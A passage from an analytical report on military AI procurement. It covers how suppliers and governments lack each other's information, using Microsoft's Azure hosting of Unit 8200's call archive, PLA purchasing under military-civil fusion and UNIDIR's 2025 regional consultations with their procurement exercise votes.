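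Congress could make the useful terms compulsory. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that suppliers document their tests, training data and known failure modes before they can win a contract. Under that rule, Anthropic would have been required to disclose what it warned about weapons, and its competitors would have had to make their own disclosures. But Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025) warned that the annual defence bill would weaken both the testing requirements and the cost disclosures that let the Pentagon check contractors' claims.

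A supplier that wants to hold a government to a usage policy also has to find out when the government breaks it. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach from a leak or a news report.

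## Microsoft, Israel's Unit 8200 and what suppliers cannot see

Microsoft learned from press reports that a customer had breached its usage policy. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians, and seven weeks after the report the company cut off the unit's access to some of its services.

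The Israeli military knew how it was using Microsoft's technology, but Microsoft said its headquarters did not. The Pentagon often has the opposite problem, because its suppliers have facts that it lacks.

### The archive of phone calls

Unit 8200 is roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. It has long intercepted Palestinian calls, but it used to choose its targets first and record only their calls. Its own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, wanted to record the whole population's calls, but the unit's servers did not have enough space.

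The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in the company and Israeli intelligence, reports that Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle in late 2021. Engineers from both sides then built a separate area of Azure with extra security, and the system began operating in 2022. It typically kept calls for about a month, so officers could listen to earlier calls by someone who had only just attracted their attention.

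Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped to prepare air strikes. According to one, officers planning to strike a person in a crowded area would examine the calls of people nearby. Several said the system had prevented attacks on Israelis, and one said officers searched it for an excuse when they wanted to arrest someone. The leaked documents support the account of the system's engineering and scale, but the claims about strikes and arrests rest on anonymous testimony.

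The Israeli military also bought AI from Microsoft. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times the level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the military transcribed and translated intercepted calls on Azure and could check the results against its own targeting systems. The military says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but one officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect translations.

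### Two reviews

By May 2025, before the Guardian's report, Microsoft had investigated its work for the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft (2025) said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does in other companies' clouds, and that the review covered neither. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, reported that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish the firm's report, and would not say whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military.

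Arab News, citing the Guardian, reported that the review's conclusion rested on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, and that executives in the United States later came to doubt those assurances. The Institute for Human Rights and Business concluded in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that the review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least."

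Microsoft also had a warning from outside the company. Three months before it announced that it had found nothing, the Associated Press reported that intercepted calls were being transcribed on Azure. The August report was harder to dismiss because it named the customer, the country where the data was stored and the approximate volume, all of which Microsoft could check against its own records.

For the second review, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling and technical consultants. They read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open any of the ministry's files. They found evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that this evidence supported "elements of" the Guardian's reporting and that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions.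 In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

Smith did not say which allegations Microsoft had confirmed. Sources told the Guardian that the company had privately told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken its terms, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's report. The Israeli military had denied in August that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data, in a statement that the Guardian added to its report. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's records of the ministry's storage use.

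### Why headquarters saw so little

Microsoft's knowledge was limited partly because hospitals, banks, ministries and other customers store files with a cloud company on the understanding that it won't read them. Smith said that Microsoft does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation. It still knows how much storage it has sold, but it can't tell from that figure what is being stored. The leaked files suggest that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were stored in the Netherlands in July 2025, which the Guardian equated to about 200 million hours of audio. The same space could hold just under 4 million hours of drone video, at perhaps 3 gigabytes an hour. Heavy use of transcription would suggest that much of the material was speech, but wouldn't show who was speaking.

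Microsoft sees even less on a customer's own servers, because it may not know how much data the customer stores there. The Israeli government also has a cloud contract with Google and Amazon, called Project Nimbus, and Microsoft's records contain nothing about it.

Classified work can keep facts from a company's headquarters even when its own employees know them. Microsoft told its engineers not to mention Unit 8200 by name. Several employees who managed projects for the unit had served in it or were still reservists. According to sources cited in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026), the inquiry examined conflicts between employees' duties to the company and their support for the military.

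Google accepted such a division in advance. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal report that warned of this problem before Google signed the Nimbus contract. The Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* relates that Google would have "very limited visibility" into Israel's use of its software. According to The Intercept, the documents also provide for a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the state that they could not share with Google. The executives who enforce the usage policy could therefore have employees who know of a breach but are not allowed to tell them. Google declined to answer detailed questions about what it can see.

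Microsoft also had a commercial reason not to ask. In 2023 it expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The documents suggest that some engineers knew the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," one source said. Microsoft replied that Nadella attended only the last ten minutes of the 2021 meeting, that nobody discussed the content of the data, and that it had not been aware of any surveillance of civilians. According to the company's own record of the meeting, however, Nadella suggested moving gradually towards 70 per cent of the unit's data. These accounts can both be true, since he could have backed the plan without asking what the unit meant to store. Privacy terms and secrecy rules would have kept him from accessing the recordings, but he could still have asked what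 kind of data the unit planned to store.

### After the cut-off

Within days of the August report, Unit 8200 apparently moved the archive, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands without waiting for the review. Intelligence sources said that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Israeli officials told the local press that the unit had backed up its data and that the cut-off had done "no damage to the operational capabilities of the IDF" (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). The officials had reason to play down the loss, but their claim is plausible because the unit had seven weeks' warning. Stored recordings are also much easier to move than a model built into classified software, as the Pentagon found with Claude.

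Microsoft enforced its terms on its own servers, but this probably did not end the surveillance, and the company can no longer see even how much data is involved.

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left along with several other managers. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* linked his departure to a team from abroad that had examined how reliably the branch reported to headquarters, and said the leadership apparently feared other hidden breaches. The same month EFF, an American digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and three other organisations in asking Microsoft to publish its findings.

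The company published a five-page account in June, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It said that the factual findings had not changed and announced five measures:

- stricter review of national security contracts before signing
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security, and of how they apply as circumstances change
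- more guidance for employees on those policies
- a channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish

None of these measures lets Microsoft look at what a customer stores. Most aim to get more information from its own staff, which makes sense after the first review. But an engineer can report a problem only if she knows enough about the law of war to recognise one. Microsoft still sells software, cloud services and AI, including translation, to the Israeli defence ministry.

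Outsiders have turned to European data protection regulators, who can demand records from Microsoft even though the AI Act exempts military uses. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's regulator about the stored calls, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* (2025). On 7 December 2026 two other groups asked the Dutch regulator to investigate Microsoft's hosting of an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits. This case also began with a leak. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups' evidence includes technical logs from a Microsoft whistleblower.

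### What a legal reviewer would have needed

Israel has not joined the 1977 protocol, so the duty of legal review in Article 36 does not bind it, though the duty to take precautions in attack does. Even a ministry that reviews every new weapon might overlook rented storage and a translation service, because neither looks like one. Yet an officer may decide whom to strike partly on the basis of a translated call. A reviewer who noticed this would have had to put questions to both sides:

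| Question | Unit 8200 | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| How much data is there, and where? | Knows | Knows, for its own cloud |
| Whose calls are they? | Knows, or can find out | Can't tell without opening the files |
| Which strikes relied on a call? | Can trace this if it kept records | Can't tell |
| How often is the translation wrong? | Can check a sample against the recordings | Can test the software on other speech |
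| What will the next update change? | Knows what the supplier discloses | Knows for its own software |

Unit 8200 could answer most of these questions, but a reviewer can't just take the word of the unit under review, and nobody outside the unit had both kinds of knowledge. A senior source at Microsoft said the company had told Israeli officials that they must not use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes. Sources in the unit said that officers used the archive for that purpose, and having the rule in writing did not help Microsoft find out.

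A government is better placed than a supplier to close this gap. It can order its own forces to open their logs to a cleared reviewer, and it can use the contract to obtain the supplier's test results and notice of updates. Israeli government lawyers did examine the cloud project, but the concern described in the leaked papers was about foreign law. In 2022 the Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting the service if the companies' role became public. This warning about the supplier's legal exposure came three years before its headquarters, by its own account, knew of the surveillance. The press investigations mention no review of the archive's use in targeting, though any such review would probably be secret.

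Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, doubts that governments will provide this scrutiny. He argues that Unit 8200, criticised for missing the Hamas attack, has strong reasons to collect more intelligence, and that courts tend to defer to the executive on national security. Technology companies may then be the only effective check. But he also questions how well placed they are to judge, and Microsoft's position supports his doubt. The company could verify neither the attacks that the archive had reportedly prevented nor the harm it had done, so it could not weigh one against the other. Berger also warns that security agencies may respond to cut-offs by avoiding private suppliers, especially foreign ones. An outside company would then have no bills or emails to examine.

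### Why both sides keep quiet

Secrecy about failures can suit both the customer and the supplier. Pozniak and Sania (2026) write in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that, in foreign policy and war, states have strategic reasons to hide the tasks they give to AI, the data and models they use, and the standards they test them against. States are also reluctant to admit errors, and developers face commercial and contractual pressure not to disclose failures in classified settings. Pozniak and Sania conclude that the deployments with the gravest consequences are the least visible. They screened almost 80,000 records of research papers, mostly by title and abstract, and identified only 12 that directly addressed the evaluation of AI for foreign policy. Their search of public papers would have missed any secret tests, though outsiders can't learn from those anyway.

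The use of AI translation in Gaza fits their argument fairly well. Microsoft declined to answer the Associated Press's questions about how its AI helped to translate and sort intelligence, and the Israeli military declined to answer detailed questions about commercial AI. The military said only that its AI tools produced more targets "but not at the expense of accuracy", and gave no error rate.

OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, sometimes invents text. But the records the Associated Press saw do not identify which OpenAI models the Israeli military used, so the public does not know whether this fault affected anyone in Gaza. OpenAI may not know either. It said it had no partnership with the military, which bought access to OpenAI's models through Azure.

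Some of this secrecy is justified. If an army published the dialects its software handles poorly, the people it was tracking could switch to them. Pozniak and Sania therefore propose ways to test systems without publishing secrets, such as secure access for outside evaluators, redacted documentation, and invented scenarios. For translation, testers could record actors speaking Gazan Arabic over poor phone lines and count the mistakes. The supplier would learn how its software performs on the relevant kind of speech without anyone outside the unit hearing a real call. A reviewer would still need the unit's own records to learn whether officers check a translation before they order a strike.

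## China's armed forces and their private AI suppliers

In the American and Israeli cases, neither the customer nor the supplier could easily make the other hand over what it knew. China's government can demand information from companies, at least on paper. There is much less evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has enough people who can use that information. China may therefore have a knowledge gap too, although many people assume it doesn't because its government can direct companies and take their technology.

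### Military-civil fusion and the power to compel

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its civilian and defence economies so that the armed forces can draw on civilian technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to a nearly opposite policy from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, hoping to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his plans for defence. Officials now use the term less often in public, but their aims seem unchanged.

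Much of the policy is procurement reform. The government wants civilian firms to bid for military contracts, partly to get their technology and partly to make the established state-owned arms makers compete.

Other laws give the state the power to compel companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and military intelligence bodies may request this help. The Data Security Law of 2021 obliges companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property once it has ordered a mobilisation. The United States has some similar powers, including those in the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. But Anthropic was able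 to sue and won part of its case, which a Chinese company could hardly count on doing.

These laws still don't amount to a system for checking military AI. One covers intelligence work and another national emergencies, but a procurement officer needs a supplier's test results in peacetime, before signing an ordinary contract. Officials also can't get results by ordering a company to hand them over if nobody ran the test, and a company that can't refuse a request may still omit a known fault if the officer reading its reply won't notice.

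### Who sells AI to the PLA

The best public evidence on how the policy works comes from purchasing records. McFaul and his colleagues, who work at CSET, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts:

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
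|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The figure of about 410 is calculated from the average value and the share of notices that give no value.)

Companies that report no state ownership won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the disclosed money, while state companies won about a quarter of the contracts and 63 per cent of the money. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state companies or research institutes with long-standing military ties.

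The PLA gets at least some of its AI much as other armies do, by inviting bids and paying the winner. According to McFaul and his colleagues, a firm that wins a public contract may gain access to unadvertised ones, earn higher margins than in the civilian market and qualify for subsidies. The government would have less need to offer these rewards if it could get everything it wanted by decree. But award notices record only purchases, so they wouldn't show it if an agency ordered a company to hand over its files.

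It is also hard to separate private companies from state ones. The study counts a company as non-state if it doesn't report state ownership, but the researchers think many such firms almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The most successful non-state company, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech translation and one for a decision-support system. Its former parent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among those who ultimately benefited from the new ownership. Another company, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA a complete combat drone, which is rare for a firm outside the state sector. The company was founded by a former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in it. Officials may learn a good deal from such companies through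 investors and former colleagues, without using legal powers.

The Chinese state also employs many people who build military AI. Research institutes owned by state companies won 121 of the contracts, worth $132.9 million. This is the strongest argument that the knowledge gap is smaller in China than in the United States, since the Pentagon has no comparable group of state-owned suppliers. But these engineers work for the seller, so the PLA still needs someone else to check their results.

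The contracts with a published value add up to $535.5 million over two years, less than half the ceiling of Palantir's contract for Maven. The study does not cover classified purchases, so the true total is almost certainly higher.

### DeepSeek and other commercial models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, makes language models that the PLA has requested by name. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that dozens of military procurement documents from the previous six months had called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Jamestown researcher Sunny Cheung had analysed several hundred tenders, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, found signs of DeepSeek use in a dozen PLA tenders but could not verify all those that Jamestown had seen. China's defence ministry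 and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. In April 2026 the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reported that the PLA had also requested models from Alibaba and iFlytek.

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how they respond, so anyone can download a model and run it. The PLA can test one on its own computers for as long as it likes, without asking the company or legally compelling it to cooperate. But DeepSeek doesn't release the training data or its own record of faults with the weights, and China's adversaries can study the weights too.

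The PLA often buys such a model through another company, as the hypothetical European ministry did. One intermediary is DataExa, a Xiamen firm that also serves China's central bank. It supplies the PLA with software built on large models, and in March 2026 it launched MilClaw, a military version of the AI agent OpenClaw, according to China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. DataExa knows what it added, but it may know little about how another developer trained the underlying model.

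Chinese law helps even less when the developer is abroad. *Artificial Eyes*, a report on Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had adapted both foreign and domestic language models. The PLA has no practical way to compel a foreign developer to disclose what went into its model.

### Officers, testers and data

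The PLA hopes that AI will make up for weaknesses in its staff. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for decision-support systems, including some for targeting. Many armies want such systems, but the paper suggests the PLA may want them especially because it distrusts its officers' judgment. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) observes that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around the PLA's lack of combat experience.

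This makes the shortage of expertise more dangerous, because an officer who needs software to choose a target well will have trouble recognizing its mistakes.

Chinese experts have described some of the practical problems themselves. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on the 59 that discussed obstacles, 20 of them by authors at the PLA or its academies. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others said that the PLA kept such poor track of its data that neither its own units nor its suppliers could find it. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and several authors doubted that data from exercises could prepare a system for combat. They also complained of high testing costs and a lack of agreed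 standards for testing AI weapons.

The PLA has almost complete authority over its own units, yet by these accounts it had not produced usable records. Giving it more power over private companies would not fix that.

The articles are imperfect evidence. Authors outside the PLA may not know about its best systems, and those inside can't write freely about them. Censorship probably removes some criticism, but researchers who want funding have a reason to emphasize what is missing. The articles also predate DeepSeek, so some of the problems they describe may have eased.

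There is even less direct evidence about staff numbers. Bresnick notes that the articles raised concerns about the workforce, but he did not analyse those concerns. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, he says it is unclear whether the PLA has the technically skilled people it needs. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the same CSET researchers consider the United States ahead in technical talent. But a country's supply of engineers does not reliably indicate how many work in its military test offices, as the Pentagon's vacancies show.

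The PLA seems to be working on the problem, partly by buying help. The contracts that McFaul and his colleagues found include one for Beijing Jiaotong University to build a module and test environment for checking a type of machine learning. Tsinghua University won another for software that generates false targets for drones, which could be used to test how easily a drone's targeting system is fooled. Such contracts bring in tools and some expertise, but the PLA still needs its own people to decide what counts as passing a test.

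China's armed forces may have little time to review the AI systems they order. Many of the procurement requests that Probasco and her colleagues read allowed only three to six months for delivery. That is reasonable for a prototype, and most of these projects were probably trials. But Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which China joined in 1983, requires it to review new weapons, and a careful review could take as long as the whole project. Pressure for speed is also growing. In April 2026 the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, cited the war in Iran and urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Liu, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*).

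### Why states choose different kinds of control

Political scientists have tried to explain why governments sometimes build military technology themselves and sometimes leave it to companies. State-centred theories predict that a government will build its own capacity so that it depends on nobody. Market-centred theories predict that it will encourage private firms and regulate them lightly. A third group of theories predicts that governments will mostly keep to what their institutions are used to doing.

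For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at commercial AI firms. He found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, and that they preferred quick, flexible contracts with negotiable terms.

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that none of the three theories explains why the United States has kept changing its approach. In their view, a government wants suppliers that are both highly skilled and easy to control, but can't have the most of both. Skilled companies are hard to supervise, and close supervision makes them less inventive. What a government chooses depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intense its rivalry with other powers is:

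| Technological change | Rivalry | Expected approach | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Develop technology jointly with companies | 1990s |
| Strong | Moderate | Light rules and self-regulation | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Moderate | Strong | Build the state's own capacity | Mid to late 2010s |
| Strong | Strong | Strict rules and close oversight | Early 2020s |

The American history fits their theory, perhaps too neatly. They class technological change in the later 2010s as moderate, mainly because patenting levelled off for a time, even though Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Recent events fit the theory only partly. The Pentagon has been dictating terms to its AI suppliers, as the theory would predict, but it has also cut the testing staff that close oversight requires.

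Johansen and Kruck did not study China, but they expect it to face the same trade-off, and the purchasing records suggest they are right. The PLA has the most control over the state arms companies, but Probasco and her colleagues write that these have struggled to develop the technology it now wants. The PLA therefore publishes unusually detailed requests to attract commercial firms, but many of them exclude any company less than three years old. This rule may keep out unreliable bidders, but the new companies it excludes may have the best engineers.

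China combines approaches that the theories treat as alternatives. The state owns large suppliers, pays private ones to compete, and has laws it could use to compel all of them to cooperate. This gives Chinese officials more ways to get information than the Pentagon has, but they still need people who can interpret it.

### What closed sources hide

Nobody outside China can say how often the PLA has used its legal powers to obtain an AI company's records, how many AI specialists it employs, or how accurate its targeting software is. Researchers must rely on what Chinese institutions choose to publish. For example, in a study for the RAND Corporation, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) examined the PLA's thinking using more than 100 journal and newspaper articles, along with officers' public statements.

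The procurement documents are more concrete, but they show only what the PLA wanted. Probasco and her colleagues could not tell whether the projects produced anything that worked or that troops used. The requests are no longer online, and CSET has withheld references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers can't easily check its interpretation.

This secrecy distorts comparisons with the United States, where GAO publishes its findings on Pentagon vacancies. China's military auditors publish nothing comparable, so a similar shortage in the PLA could last for years without outsiders learning of it.

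## States that buy military AI and the United Nations talks

The United States and China have domestic companies that build frontier models, but most other states expect to buy military AI from abroad. They cannot order a foreign supplier to disclose its records, and few spend enough to set the contract terms.

The fullest public account of how these governments see their position comes from five regional meetings in 2025. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened them to prepare for a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute in Geneva, ran the discussions. The REAIM summits are separate from the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme. Afina, who attended all five meetings, summarises them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026).

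### What buyers told UNIDIR

Government officials were the main participants in each meeting. People from companies, universities, civil society groups and international organisations joined them for an exercise and for separate discussions.

| Region | Place and date in 2025 | Some concerns that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | Seoul, 20–21 May | Lack of funding, and too few voices from the Pacific Islands |
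| Europe and North America | Geneva and online, 5 June | Demand for fast production, partly because of the war in Ukraine |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Islamabad, 17–18 June | Human control, and AI's part in nuclear escalation |
| Africa | Nairobi, 27–28 August | Armed groups acquiring AI, and a lack of local data and technical literacy |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | New York and online, 8–9 December | Risks before benefits, and no established community of experts |

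Most of the states said they would probably buy AI systems from abroad. They worried that a foreign company would train its system on data from elsewhere. They wanted suppliers to pass on knowledge as part of the sale and to keep doing so afterwards. In the wider discussions, participants said that buyers first need to learn what kinds of information a company can provide, for instance about its tests, data sources and use of artificially generated data.

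Participants therefore wanted an international guideline on what to expect from suppliers. They also thought the buying state should run the tests itself, or at least approve them, and do its own maintenance where possible. But they acknowledged that many developing countries could not afford some of these measures. States described shortages of skilled people, money and computing infrastructure, and some asked who would provide capacity-building while rich countries were cutting international aid.

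They also distrusted suppliers for commercial reasons, since a company might sell the same system to a hostile neighbour. Some participants suggested contract clauses to prevent this, to be judged case by case.

The regions wanted AI for different purposes, which affects what a buyer has to check. Several Latin American and Caribbean states said that their armed forces mainly do non-combat work, such as building airports, and some objected to listing greater lethality among the "opportunities" of responsible AI. A force that wants software for disaster relief can accept errors that would be intolerable in a targeting system. In many of the West Asian and Middle Eastern states that attended, government agencies do much of the research, so officials expected to keep more control over data and maintenance.

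One state had already set up a unit in its armed forces to check that its use of AI complies with international humanitarian law, and another had a framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy. Afina mostly describes such practices without naming the state, so outsiders can't easily check how well they work. Many of the African strategies that cover military AI appeared in 2024 and 2025.

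### An exercise in buying under pressure

At each meeting, participants played officials of a country in an escalating conflict. They had two months to buy three AI systems:

- electronic warfare equipment, to disrupt the enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals
- a swarm of stealthy uncrewed craft that navigate by themselves, to find and track goods the enemy is smuggling (boats in Seoul, aircraft elsewhere)
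- a decision-support system, added to existing battle-management software, to help commanders with decisions that include using force

UNIDIR gave participants a list of ten possible assurances, such as a clause in the contract or a right to information. For each system, each person voted for their top three. The next table shows each assurance's share of the votes for the decision-support system, the closest of the three systems to Maven.

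| Assurance (per cent of the region's votes) | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Regular performance reviews | 10.9 | 12.6 | 16.1 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| Audits by an independent body | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Buyer takes over all maintenance | 14.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 14.7 |
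| Buyer takes over decommissioning | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Full information on training data and tests before deployment | 17.1 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Digital forensics | 7.0 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| Supplier must keep the system reliable | 20.9 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Supplier must disclose new vulnerabilities | 6.2 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Supplier keeps a backdoor to look for vulnerabilities | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

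(The published shares for Europe and North America add up to only 93.4.)

Each person had three votes, so an assurance that everyone chose would get 33.3 per cent of the votes. The 16 to 18.5 per cent for legal reviews therefore means that about half the voters in every region chose them. For electronic warfare, the share for legal reviews ranged from 3 per cent in West Asia and the Middle East to 23.3 per cent in Europe and North America. Several participants explained that software that advises on the use of force affects compliance with the law of armed conflict more directly.

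For the swarm, the supplier's duty to keep the system reliable came first in four regions, with 18.8 to 23.9 per cent. In Latin America and the Caribbean, legal reviews came first, with 25 per cent.

Regional support for information from before deployment differed most clearly in the vote on electronic warfare. Such information received 20.7 per cent in Africa, 18.2 in West Asia and the Middle East and 15.8 in the Asia-Pacific, but 6.7 in Europe and North America and none in Latin America and the Caribbean. Afina lists it among the assurances on which votes for this system concentrated most consistently, but that reading is too strong for these figures.

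Support for letting the supplier keep a backdoor never exceeded 4.5 per cent in any region for any system. Many participants wanted to take over all maintenance from the supplier, but most of them said they lacked the people and technical means to maintain the most advanced systems. A state that shuts the supplier out and has no engineers of its own will have nobody to fix the system. Outside auditors could supply some of the missing expertise, but participants worried about confidentiality. They suggested vetting the auditors or having another government body or a parliamentary body do the audits.

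The second half of the exercise dealt with what to do after an AI system causes unintended consequences, including through a malfunction. (The Geneva meeting ran out of time for it.) Participants wanted procedures for suspending the system, tracing the decision and checking the supplier's responsibility under the contract. They warned that if a contract leaves liability unclear, buyers in the Global South may have no effective legal way to pursue a foreign supplier.

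The votes come from small groups. The Latin American and Caribbean shares for electronic warfare are all consistent with a total of 24 votes, or eight people with three votes each. The same calculation suggests that about ten people voted in Geneva, 22 in Islamabad, just over 30 in Seoul and 45 in Nairobi. One vote therefore changed a Latin American share by about four percentage points and an African share by less than one. The 3.2 per cent that Europe and North America gave to information about the decision-support system was probably a single vote, which is too little to support a theory about the region.

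The voters also included people from industry, universities and civil society, so the results do not show what governments want. Afina warns against reading them as regional positions. UNIDIR chose the ten options, and nobody had to pay for an assurance or face a supplier who refused to give it. A low score means only that participants would put three other assurances first when short of time, not that they thought it unimportant. The exercise is better evidence that a buyer's priorities should depend on the system. One standard contract for all military AI would emphasize the wrong assurances for some systems.

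### Five questions before signing

Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, offers a shorter list for real purchases. Argüello, who founded and chairs the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, argues that a state may think it is buying a capability when it is "importing dependency". She sets five questions that it should be able to answer before it signs. She does not say who in a ministry could answer them, but the work divides roughly like this:

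| Question | What lawyers and contract officers can settle | What needs technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls updates and remote access? | Whether the supplier may change, suspend or enter the system, and who must approve it | Whether the software has a hidden connection, and what an update changes |
| Which laws and governments bind the supplier? | Most of it, including export controls, sanctions and orders from the supplier's home state | Which functions depend on servers or subcontractors abroad |
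| Can the state audit, test and explain the system? | The right to documents, logs and test access | Reading the documents and running the tests |
| What happens after an incident, misuse or escalation? | Who reports it, who investigates and who can suspend the system | Working out what the system did |
| Can the state leave without losing capacity? | Who owns the data, and what help the supplier must give with a transfer | Whether another system can use the data and connections |

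A ministry without engineers can make the most progress on the question about laws and governments. Israel's Justice Ministry worked on this kind of question about the military's cloud service without needing to know how the cloud worked.

The question about testing is the hardest to answer without technical staff, but lawyers should ask for the right to test the system even if nobody in the ministry can run the tests yet. If the contract also lets the ministry share the system and the results, it can later bring in a university or an ally to help. Without the right to test, the ministry would have to renegotiate the contract first.

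Argüello also borrows the idea of an inventory from nuclear regulation. It would list the models in military use, with their versions, suppliers and data. An official could start one in a spreadsheet, although even the Pentagon has not finished counting its uses of AI.

Argüello's most debatable recommendation is that international cooperation should strengthen a state's ability to evaluate and supervise AI before giving it easier access to sensitive military systems. This would protect buyers from systems they can't control. But participants in UNIDIR's consultations also asked for technology transfer and fairer access, and several said that armed groups were already using AI. A government fighting such a group may object if states that already have the technology tell it to build an audit office first. Argüello partly answers this objection by proposing that basic help be open to every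 state, but a state under attack may still buy from whichever supplier checks its buyers least.

### Judging sales claims

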